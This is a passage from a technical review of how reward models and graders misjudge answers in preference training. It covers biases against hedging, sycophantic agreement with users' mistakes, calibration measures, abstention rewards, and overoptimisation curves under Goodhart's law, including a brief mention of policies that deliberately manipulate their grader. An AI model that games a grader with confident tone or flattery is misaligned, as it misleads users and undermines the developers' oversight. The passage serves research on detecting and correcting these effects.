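A good grader would also prefer a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated flatly, but the reward models usually did the reverse. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in only 0.7% of cases. On the mathematics and academic questions, the Skywork models scored the direct version of a right answer higher at least 95% of the time, whether or not they could identify the right answer themselves. On the general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference depended more on whether it could identify the right answer. It favoured the direct version 85% of the time when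 it could and 24% of the time when it could not.

These near-unanimous results need the same caution as the edited pairs in the study of jargon and flattery. The two versions of each answer differ only in the hedge, so even a tiny penalty for hedging would produce a lopsided result. The comparison between a hedged right answer and a direct wrong one is stronger evidence, because there the penalty has to outweigh the value of being right. The test used one hedging phrase and reward models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger graders that companies use internally may do better. Xu and colleagues found that a related bias towards elaborate answers disappeared in the most capable judges. In 2025, however, Leng and colleagues reported a pattern similar to this test's when they appended confidence scores to answers instead of hedging them.

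Reward models' bias on length has changed since 2023. The OpenAssistant model picked the right solution no more often than chance when it was concise but 84% of the time when it was padded, which is the old bias towards long answers. The four newer models picked the concise right solution 75–85% of the time and did worse when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect, so that a short wrong answer now beats a long right one. A policy in training can now raise its score more easily by shortening its answers than by padding them.

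Reward models have improved less evenly at resisting a user's wrong suggestion. Skywork-Qwen-8B followed the wrong suggestion in 24% of cases and AllenAI-Llama-8B in 58%, although both could identify the right answer when the user made no suggestion. The two models have similar accuracy on hedged answers and on concise solutions, so accuracy on those tests does not reliably predict how often a reward model defers to the user.

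### Removing a bias, and checking the content

Fein and colleagues found that the penalty for hedging was easy to remove. They ran each reward model on pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge and recorded its internal activations, the numbers from which the network computes its score. They used the average difference in activations between hedged and direct answers as a direction, and subtracted each answer's component along it before computing the score. The loss of accuracy from a hedge fell from 22.6 points on average to less than 2 points in every model, and the average RewardBench 2 score stayed at 70.1%.

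The same method failed for agreement with the user. On the academic questions, it reduced how often AllenAI-Llama-8B followed a user's wrong suggestion, from 50% to 36%. But it also reduced how often the model adopted a user's correct answer when its own was wrong, from 83% to 37%. Useful and harmful deference seem to share the same direction in the network, as one would expect when the user's suggestion is often right. So a developer who knows about the hedging penalty can probably remove it easily from models like these, but fixing agreement with the user needs more than this method.

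A grader that can check an answer's content has less need to rely on how confident the answer sounds, and some graders do catch errors. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models to give a meaningful score after every word or number instead of only at the end. In one example, the answer listed the Fibonacci sequence with a 10 in place of the 8. The score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as later numbers were correct, while an ordinary reward model's running score was noise.

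That is only one example, but Nikulkov also reports results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Nikulkov's model, trained only on whether final answers were right, scored 44.9 out of 100 on average. A larger model trained on labels for every step scored 78.3, and 87.3 on school mathematics. Graders trained on step labels can mark down a wrong solution however confidently it is written, at least in subjects where someone can label the steps.

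The amount of working shown may also matter. When Skywork-Llama-8B scored full workings to school mathematics problems, it picked the right solution 75% of the time. When it scored bare answers to such problems, with the right one hedged, it picked the right answer only 26.5% of the time. The tests also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose. But a bare answer gives a grader little to check, so tone is much of what it can score.

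## What calibration studies show about models and graders

A grader is calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities that answers are correct. For example, when it gives a set of answers an 80% chance of being correct, 80% of them are. The average score from a calibrated grader would equal the policy's accuracy. Most calibration studies measure policies' confidence in their own answers, but some recent ones look at graders.

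### Two measures and an example

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those distances, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Ten bins are common, and *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) puts a tenth of the answers in each.

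A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5.

Suppose a policy answers ten questions and gets eight right. Its calibration depends on the confidence it states.

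| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on all ten answers | 20 points | 0.5 |
| 80% on all ten answers | 0 points | 0.5 |
| 100% on the eight right answers, 90% on the two wrong ones | 18 points | 1.0 |
| 90% on five answers (three right), 70% on the other five (all right) | 30 points | 0.19 |

A policy that gets eight of ten answers right and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the two mistakes. If it instead stated 90% only on the two wrong answers, it would be badly calibrated, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could find both mistakes.

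The mix of 90% and 70% has the worst ECE, although its average confidence is 80%, the same as the policy's accuracy. ECE adds overconfidence and underconfidence together, while they cancel in the gap. The ECE of a grader's probabilities can therefore be much larger than the gap but never smaller, so a low ECE rules out a large gap on the same answers.

### Calibrated to preferences or to the truth

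A policy's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the policy is right. A reward model's prediction is calibrated if it matches how raters vote, so that when it predicts 80% of raters will prefer an answer, 80% do. An auditor needs a third quantity, a grader's probability that an answer is correct.

A reward model can predict preferences perfectly and still be badly wrong about correctness. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong. In 50 pairs the mistake is obvious, and 95% of raters choose the right answer. In the other 50 the mistake is well hidden, and 55% choose the wrong one. A reward model that predicts exactly these shares has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on preferences. But if an auditor reads its predictions as the chance that the favoured answer is right, they are 5 points too low on the obvious pairs and 55 points too high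 on the hidden ones, which gives an ECE of 30 points.

More votes from the same raters would not fix this, because they would only bring the prediction for the wrong answer closer to 55%.

### Policies before and after preference training

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after preference training is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before this training, the probability GPT-4 assigned to its chosen answers on multiple-choice questions was close to the share of those answers that were right. Afterwards, the two matched much less closely.

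Calibration also depends on a model's capability. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when it gave them a probability of about 96%. The older GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to questions without fixed options. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 70 of 100 samples name Paris, the confidence is 70%. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models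 that reasoned step by step before answering.

One proposed explanation for base models' calibration is that text prediction penalises miscalibration. If a base model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, it can predict text better by shifting some probability to other answers, and training tends to find such easy improvements. The model can only do this if it can tell in advance how likely it is to give each answer, which is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

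Reinforcement learning has no such penalty. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answer 60% of the time on some set of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point above the alternative and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the optimised policy raises the answer's probability to more than 99.99%. The answer is still right on 60% of the questions, so the policy is about 40 points overconfident, even though the reward model's scores did not depend on which answers were right.

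Overconfident probabilities can still be useful after a statistical correction. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* reports that GPT-4o Mini gave its answer a probability of 100% on 45.7% of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. After correction, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8 points on every benchmark in the study.

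### How a random number changes the reward

Users rarely see these probabilities, but they can ask a chatbot how sure it is. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models encourage policies to overstate their confidence. They used pairs of answers, one labelled as better, from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and explained the scale in a prompt.

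The researchers first compared each answer with a copy that differed only in its stated confidence. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, for both better and worse answers. A good grader would reward high confidence in a good answer but penalise it in a bad one.

In the reversed condition, the better answer had the low confidence score and the worse answer the high one. Reward models that had ranked the original pairs well chose the worse answer much more often. Every reward model in the study had this bias to some degree, and it was weaker without the prompt explaining the scale. The RewardBench labels cover qualities such as safety as well as factual accuracy, so the test covers confidence in poor answers generally, not only in false ones.

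Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used to train the policy. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They trained it further on answers with random confidence numbers, teaching it to score high confidence above low for answers raters had preferred, and the reverse for answers they had rejected. This needs no new labels, but the reward model learns to reward confidence in answers that raters like, whether or not those answers are true.

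The second correction, PPO-C, changes how the reward is calculated. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and then adjusts the reward:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average earns an extra point if the policy states full confidence. An answer 1 point below average loses a point for the same statement.

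The results below are for Llama3-8B, a small open model, when it answered without showing its reasoning. The figures are expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
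| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Both corrections reduced ECE on all six sets compared with ordinary PPO, with little change in accuracy. General quality also changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, ordinary PPO got 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical requests, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7.

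Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their table only partly supports this. For one of the two models, ECE fell on four of the six sets because accuracy rose while stated confidence was already near the top of the scale. For the other, Mistral-7B, ECE rose on five of the six sets, but by less than 2 points on each. Most of the overconfidence in these models existed before PPO. Their test of reward models shows a harmful incentive more convincingly than these results show that PPO worsened calibration.

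The corrections also did little to make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the six sets, Llama's AUROC was 0.55 before PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C. The policy mostly learned to state lower numbers overall. PPO-C's formula may be part of the reason, because the reward is linear in $s$. When the expected score is even slightly above average, the policy gets the most reward by stating 100%. With a penalty on the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it would do best by stating its actual chance of being right.

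A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, did better. It raised Mistral's average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61, which is still a weak signal.

### Rewards for admitting doubt

Developers can also reward a policy for declining to answer when it is unsure. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the policy has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $2p - 1$, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 50%. If "I don't know" also scores −1, as in a simple right-or-wrong reward, guessing is never worse than declining.

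Researchers trained two small open models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The average outcomes for Llama3.1-8B with search results available were as follows.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reward with a neutral "I don't know" | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

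Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the neutral option lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. Of the questions the policy answered, it got 70% right, up from 52%. Whether this trade is good depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and developers can adjust it by changing the reward for declining. A reward of 0.5 raises the break-even probability to 75%. On the training benchmark, this increased the share of declined questions from 24.0% to 33.7% and cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%.

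Other ways of teaching a model to express doubt can lower accuracy much more. R-Tuning, an earlier method, trains a model to write "I don't know" for questions that seem beyond its knowledge. In Wei and colleagues' version, these were the questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. On school mathematics, the resulting model declined 91.3% of the questions, and its accuracy was 2.4%, compared with 83.0% for the original model. The model trained with the neutral reward declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

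These rewards require known answers, and a language model checks each response against them. Where there are no known answers, developers must return to reward models, which tend to score hedged answers lower. A policy that had learned to express uncertainty could stop doing so after later training against such a reward model.

### Whether tone reveals certainty

Most answers don't include a numerical confidence level, so readers have to judge the model's certainty from its wording. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to classify political statements as true or false, explain each verdict and rate its own uncertainty. They adjusted those ratings to fit known verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and called the result internal certainty. They measured how assertive each explanation sounded using a version of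 GPT-4o that they had trained on human ratings of assertiveness.

In a survey, 467 Americans each rated the assertiveness of four explanations. Their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's (about 0.55), but GPT-4o's ratings had almost no correlation with internal certainty (about 0.06).

The second figure exaggerates the problem. For each statement, the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of the original explanation, and the survey used all three. The rewriting changed the tone but not GPT-4's certainty, which by design weakened the correlation between the two. In the original explanations, the correlation was 0.3. Tone therefore gives some indication of the model's certainty, but it will often mislead readers who rely on it and graders that have learned to reward it.

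### What a grader's own confidence reveals

Graders also have a degree of confidence in their verdicts. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, had a language model choose between answers A and B, and measured its confidence as

$$c = \left|\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\right|$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' reward scores is the log-odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A margin of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1.

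The verdicts were much more likely to be correct when the margin was large, on three datasets covering general preferences, programming and mathematics. "Correct" here means agreeing with the dataset's label. The label is close to real correctness in the step-by-step mathematics data and in the programming data, which pairs working code with deliberately damaged versions, but in the general data it mostly reflects a preference.

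In CAMEL, a grader's first verdict stands if the margin is at least 5. Otherwise, the grader writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.8% with first verdicts only, 81.1% with reflection on the low-margin cases and 82.9% with reflection on every case. Reflecting on only the low-margin cases achieved about 70% of the improvement from reflecting on every case, so the margin helps locate mistakes. But training made this grader less confident overall even as it became more accurate, so the same margin may mean something different in a later version, and an auditor would have to recheck any threshold after each update.

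A single calibration check can also miss errors that cancel out. A judge might overrate longer answers in half of its comparisons, underrate them in the other half, and still look well calibrated on average. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses this with multicalibration, which requires a judge to be calibrated within many groups of comparisons at once and at every level of confidence. The method, CallM, takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It then uses labelled comparisons to search for groups where that confidence is consistently too high or too low, and corrects it.

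On five datasets, CallM cut the median error linked to answer order by about 64%, to answer length by 60%, and to whether the judge's own model family had written the answers by 46%. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 points on average. The groups did not have to be specified in advance, though specifying them reduced the errors further.

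These experiments used human preferences as labels, and the paper warns that CallM inherits the limitations of those labels. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer, the correction will make the judge predict that preference more accurately. The same procedure could presumably calibrate a judge to the truth if it used true labels. Even then, its guarantees weaken for rare groups and fail for errors that the numerical summary does not capture.

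Rare errors are a particular problem because optimisation can make them common. In the example of the made-up quotations, suppose the grader's top bin holds 100 of every 1,000 ordinary answers, of which 99 are correct and one has a made-up quotation. A confidence of 99% for that bin is perfectly calibrated. After best-of-1000 selection, the grader still assigns 99% confidence to the answers users see, but only 37% of them are right.

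A low margin is a useful warning about an individual verdict, but a high margin is not good evidence that the gap is small. An outsider needs true labels to check how reliable a given margin is, and anyone who has them for the policy's current answers can estimate the gap directly. Margins can still help decide which answers experts should read first. But if the experts read only low-margin answers, they will miss the mistakes that the grader scores most highly, which are the ones that optimisation selects.

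## How the gap grows as a model is optimised against the grader

Optimisation multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the penalty weight $\beta$ is small, a grader that scores a wrong answer slightly above a correct one can therefore greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

### What a half-point lead does

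Suppose the reference policy gives a correct but hedged answer 80% of the time and a wrong but confident one the other 20%. The grader scores the hedged answer 1.0 and the confident one 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 0.5 difference in score multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $e^5$, or about 148. Those odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 37 to 1, and accuracy falls from 80% to about 3%.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
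|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 80% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 1.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.49 | 1.45 |

If both answers score above the grader's pass mark, rated quality stays at 100% while the gap widens from 20 points to 97. A developer who watches only the mean score sees steady improvement. This does not require unusually strong optimisation. Best-of-16 sampling has about the same effect, because it returns the right answer only when all 16 samples are right, which happens 2.8% of the time. If the grader instead gave the correct answer the half-point lead, accuracy would rise to 99.8%.

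Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn this into a general rule. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, and 0 if it does not. Then optimisation changes the feature's frequency by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

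The feature becomes more common exactly when answers that have it carry more exponential weight, on average, than answers that don't. Both averages are taken over the reference policy's answers, so in principle a developer could forecast the change before any training. In practice, a few rare, very high-scoring answers can dominate an average, and a modest sample would miss them.

For the same reason, gentle and strong optimisation can move accuracy in opposite directions. When $\beta$ is large, optimisation favours whichever group of answers, right or wrong, has the higher average score. As $\beta$ shrinks, the highest-scoring few in each group matter more. In one example, half the reference policy's answers to a question are right, and all of those score 1. Nine in ten of the wrong answers score 0, and the rest score 2. With $\beta = 1$, accuracy rises from 50% to 62%, so a developer who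 tested the grader only with gentle optimisation would conclude that it helps. With $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy falls below 0.1%.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the lead to the raters. If a reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, the average reward lead of agreeing answers over corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. This average can favour corrections even when most raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

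To measure how often real reward models favour wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then ran best-of-n with a different language model. Increasing n made endorsement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. Optimising against these reward models would therefore make a policy more truthful on most such prompts but less truthful on a large minority.

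They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing. Applied to confidence in the example above, the right deduction is 0.5, the wrong answer's entire lead. The remedy requires a detector that can tell when an answer endorses a false belief, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes too. They did not test the remedy in training.

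### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured the effects of optimisation from the first gains to the eventual harm. In place of human raters, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" grader. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels, and then optimised a policy against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

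They express the results in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. With the reference policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ is how fast optimisation helps at first and $b$ is how fast the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Once the gain falls below zero, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation.

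Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers is the KL divergence from the reference policy, which equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This grows so slowly that best-of-n is fairly safe in practice. If the gain from best-of-n peaked at 4 nats, a developer would reach the peak with about 150 samples per prompt but would need about 24 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each training step starts from where the last one ended.

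Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula before they had results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so its success there is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing results. They found no equally good formula for the small reward model's own score, but at large distances that score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. The two scores therefore continue to separate after the gold score peaks, and the score the developer sees does not show the peak.

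Larger reward models did better, and $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same distance between the two scores.

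At any given KL divergence, raising the KL penalty increased the small reward model's score but not the gold score. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also estimate the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance and the constants stay the same, the gold score is higher by $b\,d\log k$. Four rounds would then put the peak at four times the distance $d$ and make it four times as high, because each round can add as much to the gold score as a single-round run gains at its peak. They expect this estimate to fail when the rounds become very short.

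### What the gold grader cannot show

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the questions in the experiments, shows the limits of the approach. The policy wrote many answers, and a reward model with 12 million parameters picked the one it scored highest.

| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Small reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
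| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between n = 10 and n = 100, the small reward model switched from the right answer to a wrong one, and the gold score reflected the mistake. But the gold grader also rated the pothole, a wrong answer chosen from 30,000 candidates, above the sponge, the right answer chosen from 10. Single questions are noisy, and the curves average over many, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the gold grader makes consistently.

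Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the gap between what raters approve and what is correct. They mention raters who choose answers that only appear to do what the raters want. Measuring this gap requires training runs in which the model's outputs are scored against known answers.

### The same curve with newer methods

The problem remains in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two variants to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. Under all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away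 was weak, models were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n formula. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact form. Policy size also mattered here, unlike in the earlier experiments. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately.

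Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall with a toy case. Suppose the data hold two comparisons of answers A and B, with a rater preferring A in one and B in the other. The policy fits these data perfectly if it is equally likely to give A and B. It can do that by giving each half the time, or by always giving answer C, which no rater has seen. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training leaves much of the policy's behaviour undetermined in the same way.

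The curve also appears with graders that reason before they judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories that a language model judge would prefer, then used a larger judge's verdicts to rate the policies on a chess-style Elo scale. When the policy was trained against a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, its rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained against an untrained version of the same judge was rated 542. Stories have no correct answer, and the larger judge was trained on Reddit votes, so this result again shows drift between graders.

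### How much improvement the data can support

A developer who accepts that the curve will turn down still needs to know how high it can go. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling from the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can beat the average answer by more than

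$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum. The first bounds how much reward a policy can gain by moving away from one that ignores the comparisons, which would get the average reward. Moving $K$ nats away adds at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and minimising this bound over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second part concerns how much information the comparisons provide. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the rest. Even with the exact reward of every compared answer, a policy could do no better than give the best relevant one. About $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

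Ten times as much data therefore raises the ceiling only a little. If every comparison is relevant, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 4.69 standard deviations to 5.16, a gain of 10%. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the ceiling rises from 3.58 to 4.17, or 17%. Once a policy has reached the ceiling for its data, any further rise in its score only adds to the gap. The formula doesn't estimate how far true reward then falls.

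Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold grader and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the preference labels were noisy. The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but because the two logarithmic curves fit about equally well, it is only weak evidence for the square root.

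Each prompt had 300 comparisons, and the datasets ranged from 2 prompts to 1,000. Some of the improvement from larger datasets may therefore come from more varied prompts and not from the number of comparisons. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain even less.

### Noise, and worse than noise

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which Gao and colleagues use to interpret their curves. In the regressional kind, the score is the true reward plus noise, so selecting high scores also favours answers that the noise happened to raise. In the extremal kind, optimisation reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores mean little. In the causal kind, the score rewards something that accompanies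 quality without producing it, as a confident tone may accompany knowledge. In the adversarial kind, the policy deliberately manipulates the grader. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

The regressional kind has an exact formula. Let the score be $S = X + Z$, where the true reward $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise $Z$ is independent of it and normal with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. For normal variables, the best prediction of $X$ from $S$ is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X,S)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$. The covariance is $\sigma^2$, because the noise has nothing to do with $X$, so

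$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the slope is 0.8. An answer that scores 5 points above average then has a true reward 4 points above average, so the grader overstates it by 1 point. This gap grows with the score, but the true reward never falls, and anyone who knew the two variances could correct the score. The falling gold scores must therefore have another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly extremal Goodhart.

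*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimisation depends heavily on how the reward model's errors are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper proves that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an average score as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference policy is as close to zero as you like.

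The construction makes answers that score above a high threshold $t$ occur with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average score. Suppose $c = 10$ and the reference policy has a heavy tail, exceeding a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy gives such answers 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, it gives them 0.01% of the time, and the divergence drops to 0.002 nats for the same 10-point gain. With an exponential tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

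Such a policy behaves almost like the reference policy, so its true reward may be no higher and its KL penalty is tiny. On a pass/fail scale the damage would look small, because only 1% of answers have changed. The developer has paid for training and got a very high average score with no improvement in accuracy. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it usually would. Capping the reward prevents the problem.

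Real reward models do not seem to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to a chatbot's answers, and most of the distributions were close to normal. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. If a chatbot gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its answers, its KL divergence from the original chatbot would be 13 nats, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

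If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true reward grow without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on true reward. For example, a grader's scores might be right on average at every level of quality, exact for very good and very bad answers, and noisy for mediocre ones. Even if the noise is light-tailed, it can spread widely enough that nearly all the very highest scores go to mediocre answers the grader overrated by chance. Selecting more strongly for high scores then brings true reward back to average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

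### Why a low average error is not enough

A similar calculation helps explain Fluri and colleagues' theorem that a low average error does not guarantee low regret. The average weights each answer by how often the reference policy produces it, so a rare answer can have a very large error without changing the average much.

A grader might score right answers exactly but overrate one kind of wrong answer, whose true reward is 1 point lower. In one case, the reference policy gives the wrong answer 1% of the time and the grader overrates it by 1 point. In another, the policy gives it 0.1% of the time and the grader overrates it by 10 points. The average error under the reference policy is 0.01 in both cases. In the first, the wrong answer scores the same as the right ones, so optimising with $\beta = 1$ leaves it at 1%. In the second, it scores 9 points higher and rises to 89%. However small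 the average error, a wrong answer that is rare enough and overrated enough can still rise to 89%.

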